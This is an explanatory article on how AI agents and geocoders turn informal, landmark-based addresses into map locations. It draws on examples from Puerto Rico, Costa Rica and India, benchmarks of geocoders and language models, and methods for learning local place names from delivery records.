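# How AI agents act on informal addresses and local place names

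## Places that exist only in local usage

An informal address is a description people use to find a place that has no official street name and number, or whose official address nobody uses. It may start from a church, a mango tree, a kilometre post or a restaurant that closed years ago. Neighbours follow these descriptions easily, but software has more trouble because it needs coordinates. Courier booking and ambulance dispatch systems, for example, get them by looking words up in lists that governments and map companies compiled for other kinds of address.

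Misreading a local place description does more harm when the AI system is an agent, which can use tools to take actions, such as placing an order or sending a vehicle, as well as answer questions. Suppose someone asks for a parcel to go to "150 metres east of the old fig tree, the house with the black gate". A chatbot that misreads the phrase gives a poor answer, which the person can ignore, but an agent books a van to the wrong place, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a stranger signs for the parcel.

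The referent of a phrase is the real thing or place it picks out, in this case one particular house. Grounding means connecting a phrase to its referent well enough to act on it, and how precise that connection must be depends on the act. A visitor on foot who reaches the right corner can look around for a black gate, but a delivery drone has to identify the right yard before it lowers anything. Vendors of AI models also use "grounding" to mean feeding map data or search results to a model. A model grounded in this sense can still choose the wrong house, even if its map is accurate and up to date.

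### What residents know and databases lack

People describing a place usually give just enough detail to separate it from the other places their listener might have in mind. In a village with one bakery, "behind the bakery" is a complete address. The listener already knows which village and bakery are meant, and which side counts as behind, so the speaker leaves these details out. But a gazetteer, a list of place names with their coordinates, contains only what somebody recorded, and nobody has much reason to record the colour of a gate or where a tree used to stand.

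Authorities know about some local names but don't accept them. Residents of San Juan, the capital of Puerto Rico, say they live in Condado, Barrio Obrero or Río Piedras. *I5 Delivery Address Line*, part of the US Postal Service's addressing standard, rules out all three as the last line of an address and accepts only "San Juan". In January 2020 the U.S. Census Bureau said that many Puerto Rican addresses also need an extra line, which businesses and agencies often drop because their databases have no field for it.

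Other places never had an official name. Puerto Rico's Centro de Periodismo Investigativo reported on families in the town of Loíza who live on unnamed roads, in houses without a number or letter, and share a relative's mailbox. Raúl Ríos, a former Postal Service manager, now runs iCasaPR, a nonprofit that works on the island's addresses. He says in The Independent's *Navigating by mango trees, pink houses in rural Puerto Rico* that some owners resist having an address because they built a swimming pool without a permit.

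### Kinds of informal reference

The most common pattern is a distance and a direction from a landmark. Costa Ricans give whole addresses this way. *Lost in San José*, an episode of the Spanish-language podcast Radio Ambulante, opens with speakers who place themselves 100 metres west and 200 north of a restaurant, or 50 metres north and 250 east of a Catholic church. They then describe what the visitor will see, such as a two-storey house on the right or a brown fence. The distances in metres are all multiples of 25, so they look like estimates, and the visual detail identifies the house as a number would elsewhere.

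*ReaGeo* (2026), a language model that turns addresses into coordinates, is designed to handle locations described by their distance and direction from a landmark, because such descriptions are common in traffic accident reports and everyday talk. Its training examples for these descriptions combine a phrase of the form "so many metres north of" with a search query, place name or address in Beijing from the map service Amap. This method yields plenty of examples, but the distances are exact and the landmarks are always ones the map service already has.

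In San José, people give directions from landmarks that may no longer exist. One of the city's best-known reference points is the *antiguo higuerón*, an old fig tree that once stood at an intersection in the San Pedro district. According to *Navigating Costa Rica* in The Tico Times, an obelisk stood on Paseo Colón, a main avenue, until the 1950s, and after its demolition people began to give directions from its "scar". Puerto Ricans also give directions from Oso Blanco, a notorious prison demolished long ago, according to The Independent. Even a better current map would not help with any of these, because the places are landmarks only to people who remember them, though an old photograph or map may confirm where they stood.

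Even an address that looks formal can depend on a local name. In Puerto Rico, a street name, house number and ZIP code can all be correct and still fit several houses. USPS treats the name of the residential development, called the *urbanización* or urbanization, as the only element that identifies the right house in such cases, and says that urbanization names generally do not recur within a five-digit ZIP code. These addresses therefore work only if people include the urbanization name, and after a hurricane they may not. The US government case study *Agencies Mobilize to Improve Emergency Response in Puerto Rico through Better Data* gives the example of several houses at 123 Smith Street in San Juan, and notes that aid applications often lacked the urbanization name. USPS's *I2 Address Formats* explains that where streets have no names, the urbanization name takes the place of the street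 name in the postal database.

Even when an address has all its parts, a computer may be unable to interpret it because of their order. HUD, the US housing department, hired a firm to repair its Puerto Rican address records, in which street, urbanization, building and apartment had run together on a single line. Of the addresses the firm corrected, 83% needed a knowledgeable person to read them and work out what was wrong.

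Rural addresses on the island use kilometre markers, which the Census Bureau says are often needed to tell duplicate addresses apart. *Wrong yet Confident* (Padilla, 2026) describes Bayamón as a place where urbanization addresses sit alongside kilometre-marker ones. A marker gives a position along a road but not which side the house is on or how far up a track it is, so the rest of the directions follow the older style. The Independent's sample directions have the driver turn at kilometre 58 and go left after a large hole, and add that a driver who reaches a big breadfruit tree has gone too far.

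Some areas, such as "downtown", have familiar names but no agreed boundaries. In *Where's downtown?* (2003), Montello, Goodchild and colleagues observed that research on vague place words had mostly focused on how to represent them mathematically in software. They argued for adding the methods of behavioural science, that is, finding out from people what they mean by the word. This matters because no survey office can settle where downtown ends. If nine in ten residents count one corner as downtown and three in ten count another, those proportions are all there is to know about the edge. A database can store the proportions or a sharp boundary, but a sharp boundary would be partly invented.

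"Near" is vague in the same way. Bhattacharya, Sathya and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Impact of Discoverability of Localities and Addresses in India*, entered one author's address in the city of Agartala into Google Maps and got an area of about 76 square kilometres. Adding "near College Tilla Lake" cut this to about 3 square kilometres, which is much smaller but still equal to a circle nearly two kilometres across. The author estimated that finding the house would take another 15 to 45 minutes of asking around on arrival, with the occupant's family ties and the colour of the house as clues.

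### How common informal addresses are

The usual figure for India is that 80% of addresses refer to a landmark, which is typically 50 to 1,500 metres from the door. It comes from *What is the right Addressing scheme for India?* (Rustogi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2018), which also reports that only about 30% of addresses have the structured form of number, street and town. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so presumably some addresses have both. The structured share ranges from under 10% in small towns to around 60% in the best-ordered part of Chandigarh, a planned city.

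The 80% figure fairly supports the claim that most Indian addresses relied on a landmark as of 2018, but it shouldn't be read as a precise share. Rustogi ran data science at Delhivery, a large Indian delivery company, and was in a good position to know. However, the paper gives no citation for the figure, and it argues for a new address scheme that one of its authors helped to design. It also says that people get 20 to 30% of written postcodes wrong, while the Agartala paper, by three of the same four people in the same year, says 30 to 40% and attributes that range to a sample from Delhivery's database.

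In the same work, Rustogi and colleagues report that a landmark is on average about 400 metres from the door, and they conclude that adding one does not improve precision much. An average Indian locality covers about 1.5 square kilometres, roughly a circle with a 700-metre radius, so a landmark 400 metres away adds little for someone who already knows the locality. The Agartala case does not necessarily contradict this, because the search there began with most of a city.

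Padilla (2026), in *From Informal Addresses to Reliable Places*, reports that about 40% of households in Puerto Rico, or roughly 600,000, have no formal street name or house number. Padilla cites a January 2020 Census Bureau article, but that article estimates that 30% of dwellings have no formal address and gives no count of households. Padilla's figures imply a total of about 1.5 million households, 30% of which would be about 450,000.

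Lower counts come from iCasaPR. In the autumn of 2020, The Independent reported more than 300,000 homes without a formal address. About six years after Hurricane María struck in 2017, Centro de Periodismo Investigativo repeated iCasaPR's estimate of around 300,000 and added that no federal or local agency has an exact figure. iCasaPR bases its estimate on the number of mailboxes on rural postal routes. This method misses homes with no postal service, and in Loíza dozens of relatives may share one box, so 300,000 is probably too low. A photo caption in the Daily Herald's version of the 2020 story claims that more than half of all homes lack a formal address, but the story itself does not support this. The evidence supports only an estimate of several hundred thousand homes. The 600,000 figure should not be used until someone finds its source.

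The global figure people cite is that 75% of humanity lacks a proper address. Bhattacharya and colleagues cited it in 2018 from a 2016 *Forbes* article about What3words, a company whose business is replacing addresses with three-word codes. A newer figure of that kind is hard to find. The natural source would be the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for postal services. Its page on addressing says that many countries still lack a countrywide address infrastructure. The "four billion" on the same page counts people who cannot enjoy their full legal rights, often for lack of an identity, but people sometimes mistake such numbers for a count of missing addresses.

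UPU's more recent *Enhancing e-commerce customer experience* (2025) measures consequences, estimating that better address accuracy would raise successful first delivery attempts by a median of 5.4% across postal operators, and by up to 23% for some. Individual countries occasionally report on themselves. eTrade for all's *From postal addresses to digital infrastructure*, which features a former head of Panama's post office, says that much of the country had no consistent way of identifying locations before a new digital postcode. These sources don't establish a global share, which is large but unknown.

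### Four ways a phrase can fail to settle on a place

The kinds above describe how people word an address, but an agent should choose its response based on why the words do not lead straight to one place. There are four possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

1. Several referents fit the phrase.
2. The referent has no definite edge.
3. The referent is real but missing from the data.
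4. The phrase is mistaken.

When an address fits several places, the person who gave it nearly always knows which one they meant, and one more fact, such as the urbanization name, will settle it. Systems make mistakes when they assume that people with the same address live in the same home. After Hurricane María, FEMA, the US disaster agency, at first treated 131,986 requests for aid in Puerto Rico as duplicates because of their addresses. Staff then compared applicants' names, the number of occupants and other details, and rejected 314, according to Centro de Periodismo Investigativo. After Hurricane Fiona in 2022, the agency flagged 20,183 requests and rejected 138. In both storms, more than 99% of the flagged requests turned out not to be duplicates. These totals leave out everyone who gave up when the online form refused their address, whom FEMA could not count.

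When a place has a vague edge, one more fact does not help, because the speaker has no sharper boundary in mind. An agent asked to find a hotel downtown can pick one near the middle, which everyone agrees is downtown. If the only rooms are on the fringe, it can say so. The agent has to work out how much precision the task requires, and delivering a parcel requires far more than finding a hotel.

The danger is greater when the place is missing from the database, because a search may still return something. An agent looking for the *antiguo higuerón* could find a bar or a bus stop with a similar name and mistake it for the tree. Searching the same database harder makes this mistake more likely. The agent needs another source, perhaps a resident or an old map, and its list of candidate places has to include "none of these".

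Vincent Losasso, a biologist who moved to rural Costa Rica, describes an address made up largely of mistaken phrases in The Tico Times' *Expat Life*. He tells people he lives "500 meters north of Café del Pueblo, white house on the left". The café has closed, and at least one other restaurant has since taken its place. He and his wife made up the 500 metres. The house was once a yellow so pale that it looked white, and is now a similarly pale green. Only "on the left" is certainly true. An agent that required every phrase to match would reject the right house. Here it should look for the place that best explains why someone would give this address, and disregard the parts that fit worst.

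These conditions sometimes overlap, because a vanished landmark can fall under either of the last two, depending on the wording. "The old fig tree" correctly describes something in the past that is only missing from the data, while "north of Café del Pueblo" wrongly implies that the café is still open. Someone who knew the café would find the house with either wording, but a literal search for open businesses would fail differently for each.

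The same place can also have several names and spellings. Bhattacharya and colleagues show four documents for a single house in Bangalore, including a driving licence and an electricity bill. The house number appears in three forms, the road is Goshala in some and Ghosala in another, and the sale deed names a neighbouring community instead of the locality. The Census Bureau prints one fictional Puerto Rican address in six versions of the kind residents write. One changes *Calle 34* to "34th St", which according to USPS makes an address undeliverable. An agent comparing text can't distinguish a place listed under an unfamiliar name from one missing from the data. It could also cause this problem itself by translating an address into English in an attempt to help.

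### The parcel

The parcel example at the beginning of this section is invented, but its wording resembles that of real directions. The Tico Times's *Costa Rica Weekly News Recap for December 17 2023* (2023) quotes "100 meters east of the old higuerón tree" as a typical direction.

A customer who grew up in a town but now lives elsewhere asks an agent to send a parcel to her uncle there, at "150 metres east of the old fig tree, the house with the black gate". The agent can search a map service, book a courier, and message the customer or the uncle. The courier's booking form accepts a street address or a pin on a map. The tree came down years ago, and although older residents can point to the corner where it stood, no map marks it. The map service lists a café called The Old Fig Tree on the other side of town.

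All four conditions can occur in this one instruction. Two houses on the street might have black gates. "150 metres east" might mean anything from 100 to 200 metres, measured from the trunk or from the corner. The tree is missing from the data. The customer has not visited for some time, so the uncle may have painted the gate green. The agent knows none of this when it begins, and has only the phrase, its tools, and a café whose name looks relevant.

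## Turning a phrase into candidate places

Before the agent can book a courier for the parcel, it needs candidate places, which it can find in two ways. It can send the customer's words to a geocoder, software that turns an address into coordinates (forward geocoding) or coordinates into an address (reverse geocoding). Or it can use a language model to pick out the landmark, distance and direction, look up the landmark, and measure the distance from it in that direction. The two methods overlap because a language model often uses a geocoder to look up the landmark.

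### Inside a geocoder

A geocoder splits the text into parts, matches the parts to stored records, ranks the matches, calculates a point from the best one and attaches a description of the match. A standard address contains the information needed at each stage. *Toward building next-generation Geocoding systems* (Yin, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on all of these stages.

Parsing, the splitting stage, labels each word as a house number, street name, city, postcode and so on. Older parsers follow written rules, for example that a US address starts with the house number. Yin and colleagues point out that such rules do not apply in countries without a well-defined address system. Newer parsers learn from labelled examples and handle missing or jumbled parts better, but they usually still label only the parts of a postal address. None of those labels fits "150 metres east of",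 so a parser limited to them will probably treat 150 as a house number and "east" as part of a street name, as in East Main Street.

Some official descriptions use distances. Instructions for crash reports in Texas require a location relative to the nearest intersection, landmark or highway segment, such as 50 metres east of where Texas Avenue meets Wellborn Road. A geocoder needs extra programming to interpret that description, but both streets are in its files.

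Next, the software compares the labelled parts with a gazetteer or a street file, which lists stretches of road and the house numbers along them. To allow for mistakes, some systems compare spellings, and others convert words into codes for their sound. Neither method helps someone who types "Little River Rd" for Small Creek Road, so newer systems represent each address as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. But even the newer systems can only find places that are in the file. The file probably lists the corner where the fig tree stood as a junction of two streets, without linking it to the tree.

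Several records usually match at least partly, so the software ranks them. Many systems give more weight to rare words. In the classic version, a matching word's weight is roughly proportional to ln(N/n), where N is the number of records in the file and n is the number that contain the word. In a file of 100,000 places, a word that appears in 10,000 of them gets a weight of about 2.3, and a word that appears in only two gets about 10.8. This works well for ordinary addresses, because an unusual street name narrows the search far more than "Road" does. For the parcel phrase, this weighting favours the café called The Old Fig Tree, because "fig" is likely to be the rarest word that the phrase and the file have in common. "Black gate" doesn't match any record, so it adds nothing to any score.

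If the best record is a stretch of street, the software estimates where along it the house stands, a method called interpolation. For example, it places number 150 halfway along a block numbered 100 to 200. This assumes that every number in the range exists, that all the plots are the same size, and that they fill the block up to the corners. According to Yin and colleagues, interpolation is the most common method and may be the least accurate, and errors in street geocoding can exceed 200 metres. For a postcode or a town, the software may return the middle of the area. Some files hold a point for each building, so no estimate is needed, but these files take a lot of work to compile and often cover fewer places. If the parser has mistaken the customer's 150, a distance from a tree, for a house number, interpolation will return a position on some numbered block.

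Finally, the geocoder attaches a match-precision label, such as building, street or postcode area, which describes how exact the match is, not how likely it is to be correct. A commercial system that cannot find an address may return the postcode area instead, and the label may be the only sign of this. Researchers have proposed that geocoders also report the area likely to contain the true location, but few do because it takes extra computation. In the parcel example, the label could look reassuring even though the result is wrong, because the café is a single building with an exact position on the map.

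### Twelve geocoders on untidy addresses

*MESSY STREETS* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested geocoders on addresses exactly as they appear on web pages. The addresses came from Web Data Commons, a collection of structured data from the web. Its December 2024 edition has about 95 million records with an address. Removing duplicates and records without a street or usable coordinates left about 16.9 million records.

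They sampled from these and kept an address only if its street also appeared near the same spot in one of two open sources, OpenAddresses, a collection of address data, or OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. A language model then judged whether the two entries meant the same street. For the strictest set of 10,000 addresses, a second check required a usable street, postcode and country. The remaining addresses are still untidy. For example, one British address gives its country in German, a US address has its street name in Chinese, and another repeats its state and postcode.

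Nine commercial and three open-source geocoders each received the same 1,000 addresses from this set. A result counted as correct if it fell in the same map grid cell as the reference location, and the finest cells measured about 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the share of returned results that were in the right cell.

| Geocoder | Returned a result (%) | In the right cell (%) | In the right cell, of those returned (%) |
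|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 100.0 | 88.3 | 88 |
| MapQuest | 100.0 | 84.0 | 84 |
| ArcGIS | 99.8 | 85.3 | 85 |
| Geoapify | 99.7 | 79.1 | 79 |
| Here | 99.1 | 85.1 | 86 |
| Mapbox | 99.1 | 81.0 | 82 |
| OpenCage | 98.4 | 68.2 | 69 |
| Azure Maps | 97.2 | 81.3 | 84 |
| Pelias (open source) | 96.6 | 67.8 | 70 |
| TomTom | 94.0 | 79.4 | 84 |
| Photon (open source) | 88.1 | 62.8 | 71 |
| Nominatim (open source) | 68.2 | 55.6 | 82 |

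Gaere and von Wangenheim conclude that geocoders differ mainly in how often they return a result, and that the results they do return are broadly similar in accuracy. Nominatim, which searches OpenStreetMap data, fits this conclusion well. It returned a result for only 68% of addresses, but 82% of those results were in the right cell, about the same as Mapbox. The comparison may slightly favor Nominatim, because the addresses it returned results for were probably the easier ones. The conclusion fits OpenCage, Pelias and Photon less well, because only about 70% of their results were in the right cell.

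Nominatim often returns nothing because every word in the query has to match at the same time, so one unmatched word empties the result. Gaere and von Wangenheim examined 20 addresses that had failed this way. After they corrected the text by hand, Nominatim found all 20. Some of the original addresses contained words it could not recognise, such as a foreign country name or the Spanish *s/n*, which marks an address without a number. Others contained correct details that the search did not need, such as a suite number. In the parcel phrase, the word "gate" alone could empty the result.

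Gaere and von Wangenheim suggest that cleaning up queries before sending them could close much of the gap between open-source and commercial geocoders. They are probably right about formal addresses, since an address without its suite number still leads to the right building, but cleaning up informal addresses is risky. An agent that keeps deleting words until it gets a result will end up searching for "old fig tree" and find the café. Nominatim's empty result was more useful because it at least showed that the search had failed.

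North America (49%) and Europe (43%), where formal addresses are the norm, account for 92% of the addresses. The selection method also favors formal addresses. Gaere and von Wangenheim went through 28,000 candidates to find their strictest 10,000, and the largest group of rejects, about 7,900, had a street that matched neither open data source. Many of these may have been junk, but an address given relative to a tree that no longer exists would have failed the same check. The results are therefore good evidence about untidy formal addresses but weak evidence about informal ones. "None of these" is also never the correct answer in the strictest set, so Google Maps and MapQuest were not penalized for always returning a result.

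### From a landmark to a point

A person who knew the town would go to where the tree stood and walk east. A language model can follow the same steps. It extracts the landmark (the old fig tree), the relation and direction (east of), the distance (150 metres) and any detail for the end of the journey (the black gate). It then needs the landmark's coordinates, from memory or from a map tool. Once it has them, the offset is simple arithmetic:

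change in latitude = d × cos θ ÷ 111,320

change in longitude = d × sin θ ÷ (111,320 × cos φ)

Here d is the distance in metres, θ is the direction in degrees clockwise from north, φ is the latitude, and 111,320 is roughly the number of metres in one degree at the equator. Due east is 90 degrees, so the latitude stays the same. In a town 10 degrees north of the equator, 150 metres is about 0.00137 degrees of longitude. If the tree stood at 84.0500° west, the house is at about 84.0486° west. The formula treats the ground as flat, which makes no practical difference over this distance.

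The last step is to attach an uncertainty radius. Natural history collections have long done this by hand, because many old specimens have only a written description of where they were found. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) describes the point-radius method, in which a specialist records a point and a circle around it showing the uncertainty. The method takes 5 to 15 minutes per description.

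For the parcel, if the distance is between 100 and 200 metres, as before, and "east" could be off by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, the house could be up to about 84 metres from the calculated point. If the tree's own position is uncertain by 20 metres, the search radius grows to about 104 metres. In a built-up street, a circle of that size could contain dozens of houses, so someone still has to look for the black gate.

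### What language models get wrong

Fernando and colleagues tested whether language models could take over the specialists' work. Their New Zealand data came from about 29,000 plant records, each with known coordinates and a description of the place, such as a stream three miles south of Kaeo. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 70% of the records and tested it on 15%. Its median error was 3.6 kilometres, and 25% of its answers were within one kilometre. GEOLocate, an existing rule-based program, had a median error of 12.2 kilometres. On a similar number of records from across the United States, GEOLocate did better, with a median error of 5 kilometres compared with 19 for the trained model.

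The training seems to have helped mainly by teaching the model where places are. A version trained only on Australian records had a mean error of 1,314 kilometres on New Zealand ones. Adding a fifth of the New Zealand training records cut this to 57 kilometres. Australian collectors also describe distances and directions in English, so the wording was probably not the main obstacle. In New York State, where the records are closer together, the median error was 83 metres, which suggests that many test sites were close to sites in the training data.

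The same study compared general-purpose models on 500 of the New Zealand records. GPT-5's median error was 13.3 kilometres with a plain request and 7.2 kilometres when the prompt also told it to think step by step. A longer prompt spelled out the offset calculation: find the reference point, convert it to metres on a grid, apply the distance and direction, and convert back. This was no more accurate than the step-by-step instruction, with a median error of 7.3 kilometres. The trained Mistral model's median error was 3.8 kilometres.

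In a sample that included 59 descriptions with a stated distance, GPT-4o, an older model, became more accurate when Fernando and colleagues deleted the distances. The sample is small, but the result suggests that GPT-4o was recognising place names more than measuring distances from them.

Longer descriptions were easier to place. The trained model located 32% of descriptions over 120 characters to within one kilometre, but only 4% of those under 30 characters. The longer ones tended to mention more places and directions. This suggests an agent should keep all of a rambling instruction, since a second landmark may be on the map when the first is not. But the trained model gives no uncertainty radius, so a user cannot tell whether an answer is off by 100 metres or 40 kilometres.

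*Coordinates from Context* (Masis and O'Connor, 2025) tested the two halves of the task separately, using 1,000 places with descriptions in Wikipedia. In one test, three open models received a place's name and country and had to give the coordinates of its centre. Their average errors ranged from 215 to 326 kilometres. In the other test, the models received a description without the place's name, along with the coordinates of the other places it mentioned. They had to draw a box around the place described, and the centres of their boxes were off by 36 to 92 kilometres on average. These errors are still large, partly because many of the places are large and a few very wrong answers can raise an average sharply. But all three models were much better at working from known coordinates than at supplying them.

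In that study, the average error was 628 kilometres when one language model supplied the coordinates of the places mentioned and another worked out the location. It fell to 241 kilometres when a geocoder, Google Maps, supplied the coordinates instead. However, the models often used the outermost coordinates they received as the edges of the box, even when those points lay well outside the place described.

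Access to a geocoder can also make a model less accurate. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (Mioduski, 2025) tested models on 43 grants from around 1700, which describe land by its creeks, swamps, paths and neighbours. Without tools, OpenAI's o3 model had a mean error of 23 kilometres, and combining five of its answers reduced this to 19. GPT-4.1's mean error rose from 28.5 kilometres without tools to 37.2 with Google's geocoder. For o4-mini, a smaller model, the geocoder lowered the mean error from 41.6 to 37.6 kilometres but raised the median from 27.4 to 33.6. The final test did not include o3 with tools.

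The failures resemble the parcel's problem. Some grants mention mills and plantations that no longer exist, and searches for them returned modern places with similar names. One of the older programs in the comparison looked up St. Paul's Parish, an Anglican parish in central Virginia, and got the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 kilometres away. When a model's first search returned a wrong place, the model often averaged it with later results, which carried the error into the final answer. The sample is small, and the models may have seen maps of these grants in training, but the contrast with Masis and O'Connor's result makes sense. Places in Wikipedia are mostly on modern maps, so a geocoder can supply locations the model doesn't know. It cannot locate a mill that disappeared centuries ago, and whatever it returns may be less accurate than the model's own rough guess.

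### Newer models and their knowledge of coordinates

Models' own knowledge of coordinates gets much worse at finer scales. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) gave 14 models a pair of coordinates and asked what was there, without tools. The models named the right country in 59 to 97% of cases, the right province or state in 26 to 73%, and the right city in 1 to 23%. Moving the coordinates at random, typically by as much as a kilometre, made little difference, as one would expect if the models' knowledge is coarser than that. City accuracy averaged 14.7% in North America and 2.6% in South Asia, which includes India, where addresses often rely on landmarks.

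Arithmetic is less of a problem, at least for the strongest models. On GPSBench, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% at calculating both the distance and the direction between two given points. GPSBench does not test the calculation needed for the parcel, which is finding a point at a known distance and direction from another. On the closest task, finding a point part of the way between two others, GPT-5.1 scored 71.4%. Those two points were often thousands of kilometres apart, so the Earth's curvature mattered, which it does not over 150 metres. An agent that can run code has no reason to do any of these calculations without it.

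Newer models still have gaps in their knowledge of local places. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 70 street-level questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, such as the coordinates of a gym or the distance between two buildings by bike. Without tools, models from several companies scored between 0.5 and 12%, with Claude Opus 5.5 the highest. With tools that search a map database and do the geometry, they scored between 92 and 100%. GPT-6 Luna scored 3.1% without tools and 99.3% with them. Making it think harder without tools raised its score only to 4.3%, because reasoning can't supply a location the model never learned.

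Twelve further questions used nicknames and descriptions, such as "PMU" for a building listed on the map as Purdue Student Union. With map tools, GPT-6 Luna scored between 96 and 100% on these, depending on how long it spent thinking. Two of its three mistakes came from starting at the wrong Starbucks. This is the best result so far for informal wording, but it comes from one American university town whose nicknames are easy to find online. Choudhary and colleagues also kept only questions answerable from the map database and left out vague areas such as "downtown". The test shows that current models can match a familiar nickname to an existing map entry.

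Their tool for searching around a place would help the parcel agent because it does not accept a name. The model has to look the name up first and pass on the entry it found, so a failed lookup shows before any later step can build on it. *ReaGeo* instead has the model read the text and directly produce a geohash, a short string of letters and digits that stands for a cell on the map, without searching a database. This avoids the errors of a long chain of steps, but it also removes the point at which the agent could notice that the landmark is missing, since a geohash stands for some cell even if the model has never encountered the tree.

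### Finding a tree that no map marks

On the second route, a current model will easily extract the fig tree, the direction, the distance and the gate from the parcel phrase. It then searches the map service for the tree and finds the café. If it accepts that result, the formula above gives a point exactly 150 metres east of the café, on the wrong side of town. The geocoder made the same mistake by matching words. The model makes it despite parsing the phrase correctly, because it has no position for the tree.

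If older addresses mention the tree, the agent can work backwards from them to estimate its position. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to New Zealand landmarks missing from current gazetteers, including a school, a farm and a tearoom. It starts from the known position of a specimen and reverses the recorded direction to find the landmark. If somebody collected a plant one mile southeast of Maumaupaki Trig, a survey station, then the station is one mile northwest of the plant. Combining several such records narrows down the landmark's position.

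Their simplest method draws the area that each description allows and looks for the overlap, but there may be none if one description is wrong. The most accurate method gives every possible point a score for how well it fits each description, adds up the scores and picks the highest. A description with a direction and a distance contributes

−(Δθ)² ÷ (2 × 47²) − (d − d₀)² ÷ (2 × 4²)

where Δθ is how far the point is from the expected direction in degrees, d is its distance from the specimen in kilometres and d₀ is the distance the collector gave. A point that fits perfectly scores zero, and every departure lowers the score. A wrong description therefore pulls the answer off course a little without ruling it out.

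The 47 and the 4 come from comparing other descriptions in the same collection with the truth. Half of the directions were off by more than 47 degrees, and east and northeast are only 45 degrees apart. Some of that error may come from reducing a whole town or lake to one point, and a customer directing a courier along a street is probably more careful. Still, errors this large are a reason not to draw the circle too small.

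To measure accuracy, Fernando and colleagues hid the coordinates of 365 known places, each of which appeared in at least three descriptions. The scoring method had a median error of 1.43 kilometres and placed 36% within one kilometre. A language model given the same descriptions and specimen coordinates had a median error of 1.80 kilometres and placed 31% within one kilometre. The comparison may favour the language model, because these places are all in a gazetteer and the model may have learned some of their locations in training.

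Distances in a town are much shorter. Suppose a dentist's website gives the address as 100 metres north of the old fig tree, and a school and a pharmacy also give theirs from the tree. If all three are on the map, the tree stood about 100 metres south of the dentist, and the other two addresses should lead to roughly the same corner. The dentist's address also rules out the café, which is nowhere near 100 metres away. From the corner, the agent can calculate the point 150 metres east, draw its circle and look for the house within it. We don't know how accurate this would be in a town, since the evidence comes from plant records. If no other address mentions the tree, the agent can't locate it this way, and should put "none of these" at the top of its list, above the café.

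## Learning local names from use

Delivery companies' records could help find the fig tree. They contain millions of addresses in customers' own words, often along with where the customer was or where the parcel ended up. If forty people in one part of town write "old fig tree", their locations show roughly where it stood, even if no map marks it. Companies in China and India have built systems on this idea and published results.

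### Two names for one housing estate

An alias is one of several names in use for the same place. JD Logistics, a large Chinese delivery company, lets customers write an address in any form the local courier will recognise, so its records contain many aliases. For example, some customers write LangShiLvZhou for a residential community in Suzhou whose standard name is XiGuYaYuan, and comparing the spellings would not connect the two names.

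In *POI Alias Discovery in Delivery Addresses using User Locations*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) matched different names for the same place by comparing the locations of the customers who used them. JD's shopping app records a phone's location at certain moments while its owner browses. For each name, He and colleagues pooled the recorded locations of everyone who had used it in an address. One customer's locations reveal little because they may also include an office or a parent's flat, but the locations of many customers cluster around the place they share. If two names have clusters in the same spot, they probably refer to the same place.

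Two ways of comparing the piles worked best. One finds the 640-metre square with the most points for each name, averages the points inside it, and measures the distance between the two averages. The other lays a grid over the city and scores each pair of names by

overlap = Σ(p + q) over cells where both names have points ÷ Σ(p + q) over all cells

where p and q are the shares of each name's points that fall in a cell. The score runs from 0, when the two names have no cell in common, to 1. The software declares an alias when the score passes a threshold.

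The Suzhou test used 210 million location records from about 340,000 people. In the table, precision is the share of declared aliases that were right, recall is the share of true aliases the method found, and F1 combines the two. The last column shows results for Daxing, a district of Beijing, using the Suzhou settings.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 | F1 in Daxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
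| Similar spelling | 100 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Similar meaning (Sen-BERT, a language model) | 20 | 45 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Distance between densest squares | 82 | 43 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Grid overlap | 81 | 43 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

A finer grid raised the overlap method's F1 in Suzhou to 0.62, partly because it separated neighbouring estates, whose residents use the same shops and bus stops. An even finer grid worked less well because the points for two names for the same place no longer fell in the same cells.

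About one in five of the aliases found from locations was wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for counting a community's grocery orders, the example He and colleagues give, but it is high for an agent about to send a van. The agent could treat a learned alias as a candidate place and look for a second piece of evidence. Aliases with near-identical spellings were always correct in Suzhou, so they need less checking, but they make up only a fifth of the aliases.

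### Places that nobody has listed

JD's method starts from a list of standard names, but Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company, looked for places without such a list. *Mining Points of Interest via Address Embeddings* (Ganesan, Gupta and Mathew, 2021) grouped about 6 million customer addresses, each with the phone location recorded when the customer saved it.

The software first deletes numbers, the most common words in each city and known locality names, because otherwise it tends to find whole neighbourhoods. A language model then represents each address as 300 numbers, so that "HappiStay" and "Happy Stay" get similar numbers. The software adds the latitude and longitude, with extra weight, and groups addresses that are close in both wording and position. It keeps only groups of at least 10 addresses and drops points with too few neighbours within 10 metres. A phrase of two to four words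 that appears in at least 70% of a group's addresses becomes the group's name.

This method found 74.8% more places than an older method run on the same data, and 45% of the places had no counterpart in OpenStreetMap. The typical outline lay almost entirely inside the place's true boundary but covered only 8% of the area within it. Such an outline is good enough for reaching the right compound but not for finding its gate.

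However, Ganesan and colleagues measured this accuracy only for outlines that overlapped places found by the older method and verified by staff. They did not check the additional places, which matter most here. Staff had found that 28% of the older method's results were streets or localities, so some of the 45% may be too.

The same process might pick up "old fig tree" as a shared phrase, but it would put the tree where the people who mention it live. If most of them live east of the corner, the estimate will be too far east. The distances and directions in their addresses could correct this, as with the dentist's address earlier, but Swiggy's software deletes the numbers at the start.

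### Deliveries as feedback

A completed delivery is better evidence of where an address is than a phone's location, because someone has found the door. JD Logistics uses records of completed deliveries to train AddrLLM, a language model that rewrites addresses its software can't interpret. The *AddrLLM* paper (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25,000 parcels a day go to the wrong delivery station because of these addresses. Some contain unofficial aliases or misspellings, and others combine two cities, often because the customer wants a regional discount.

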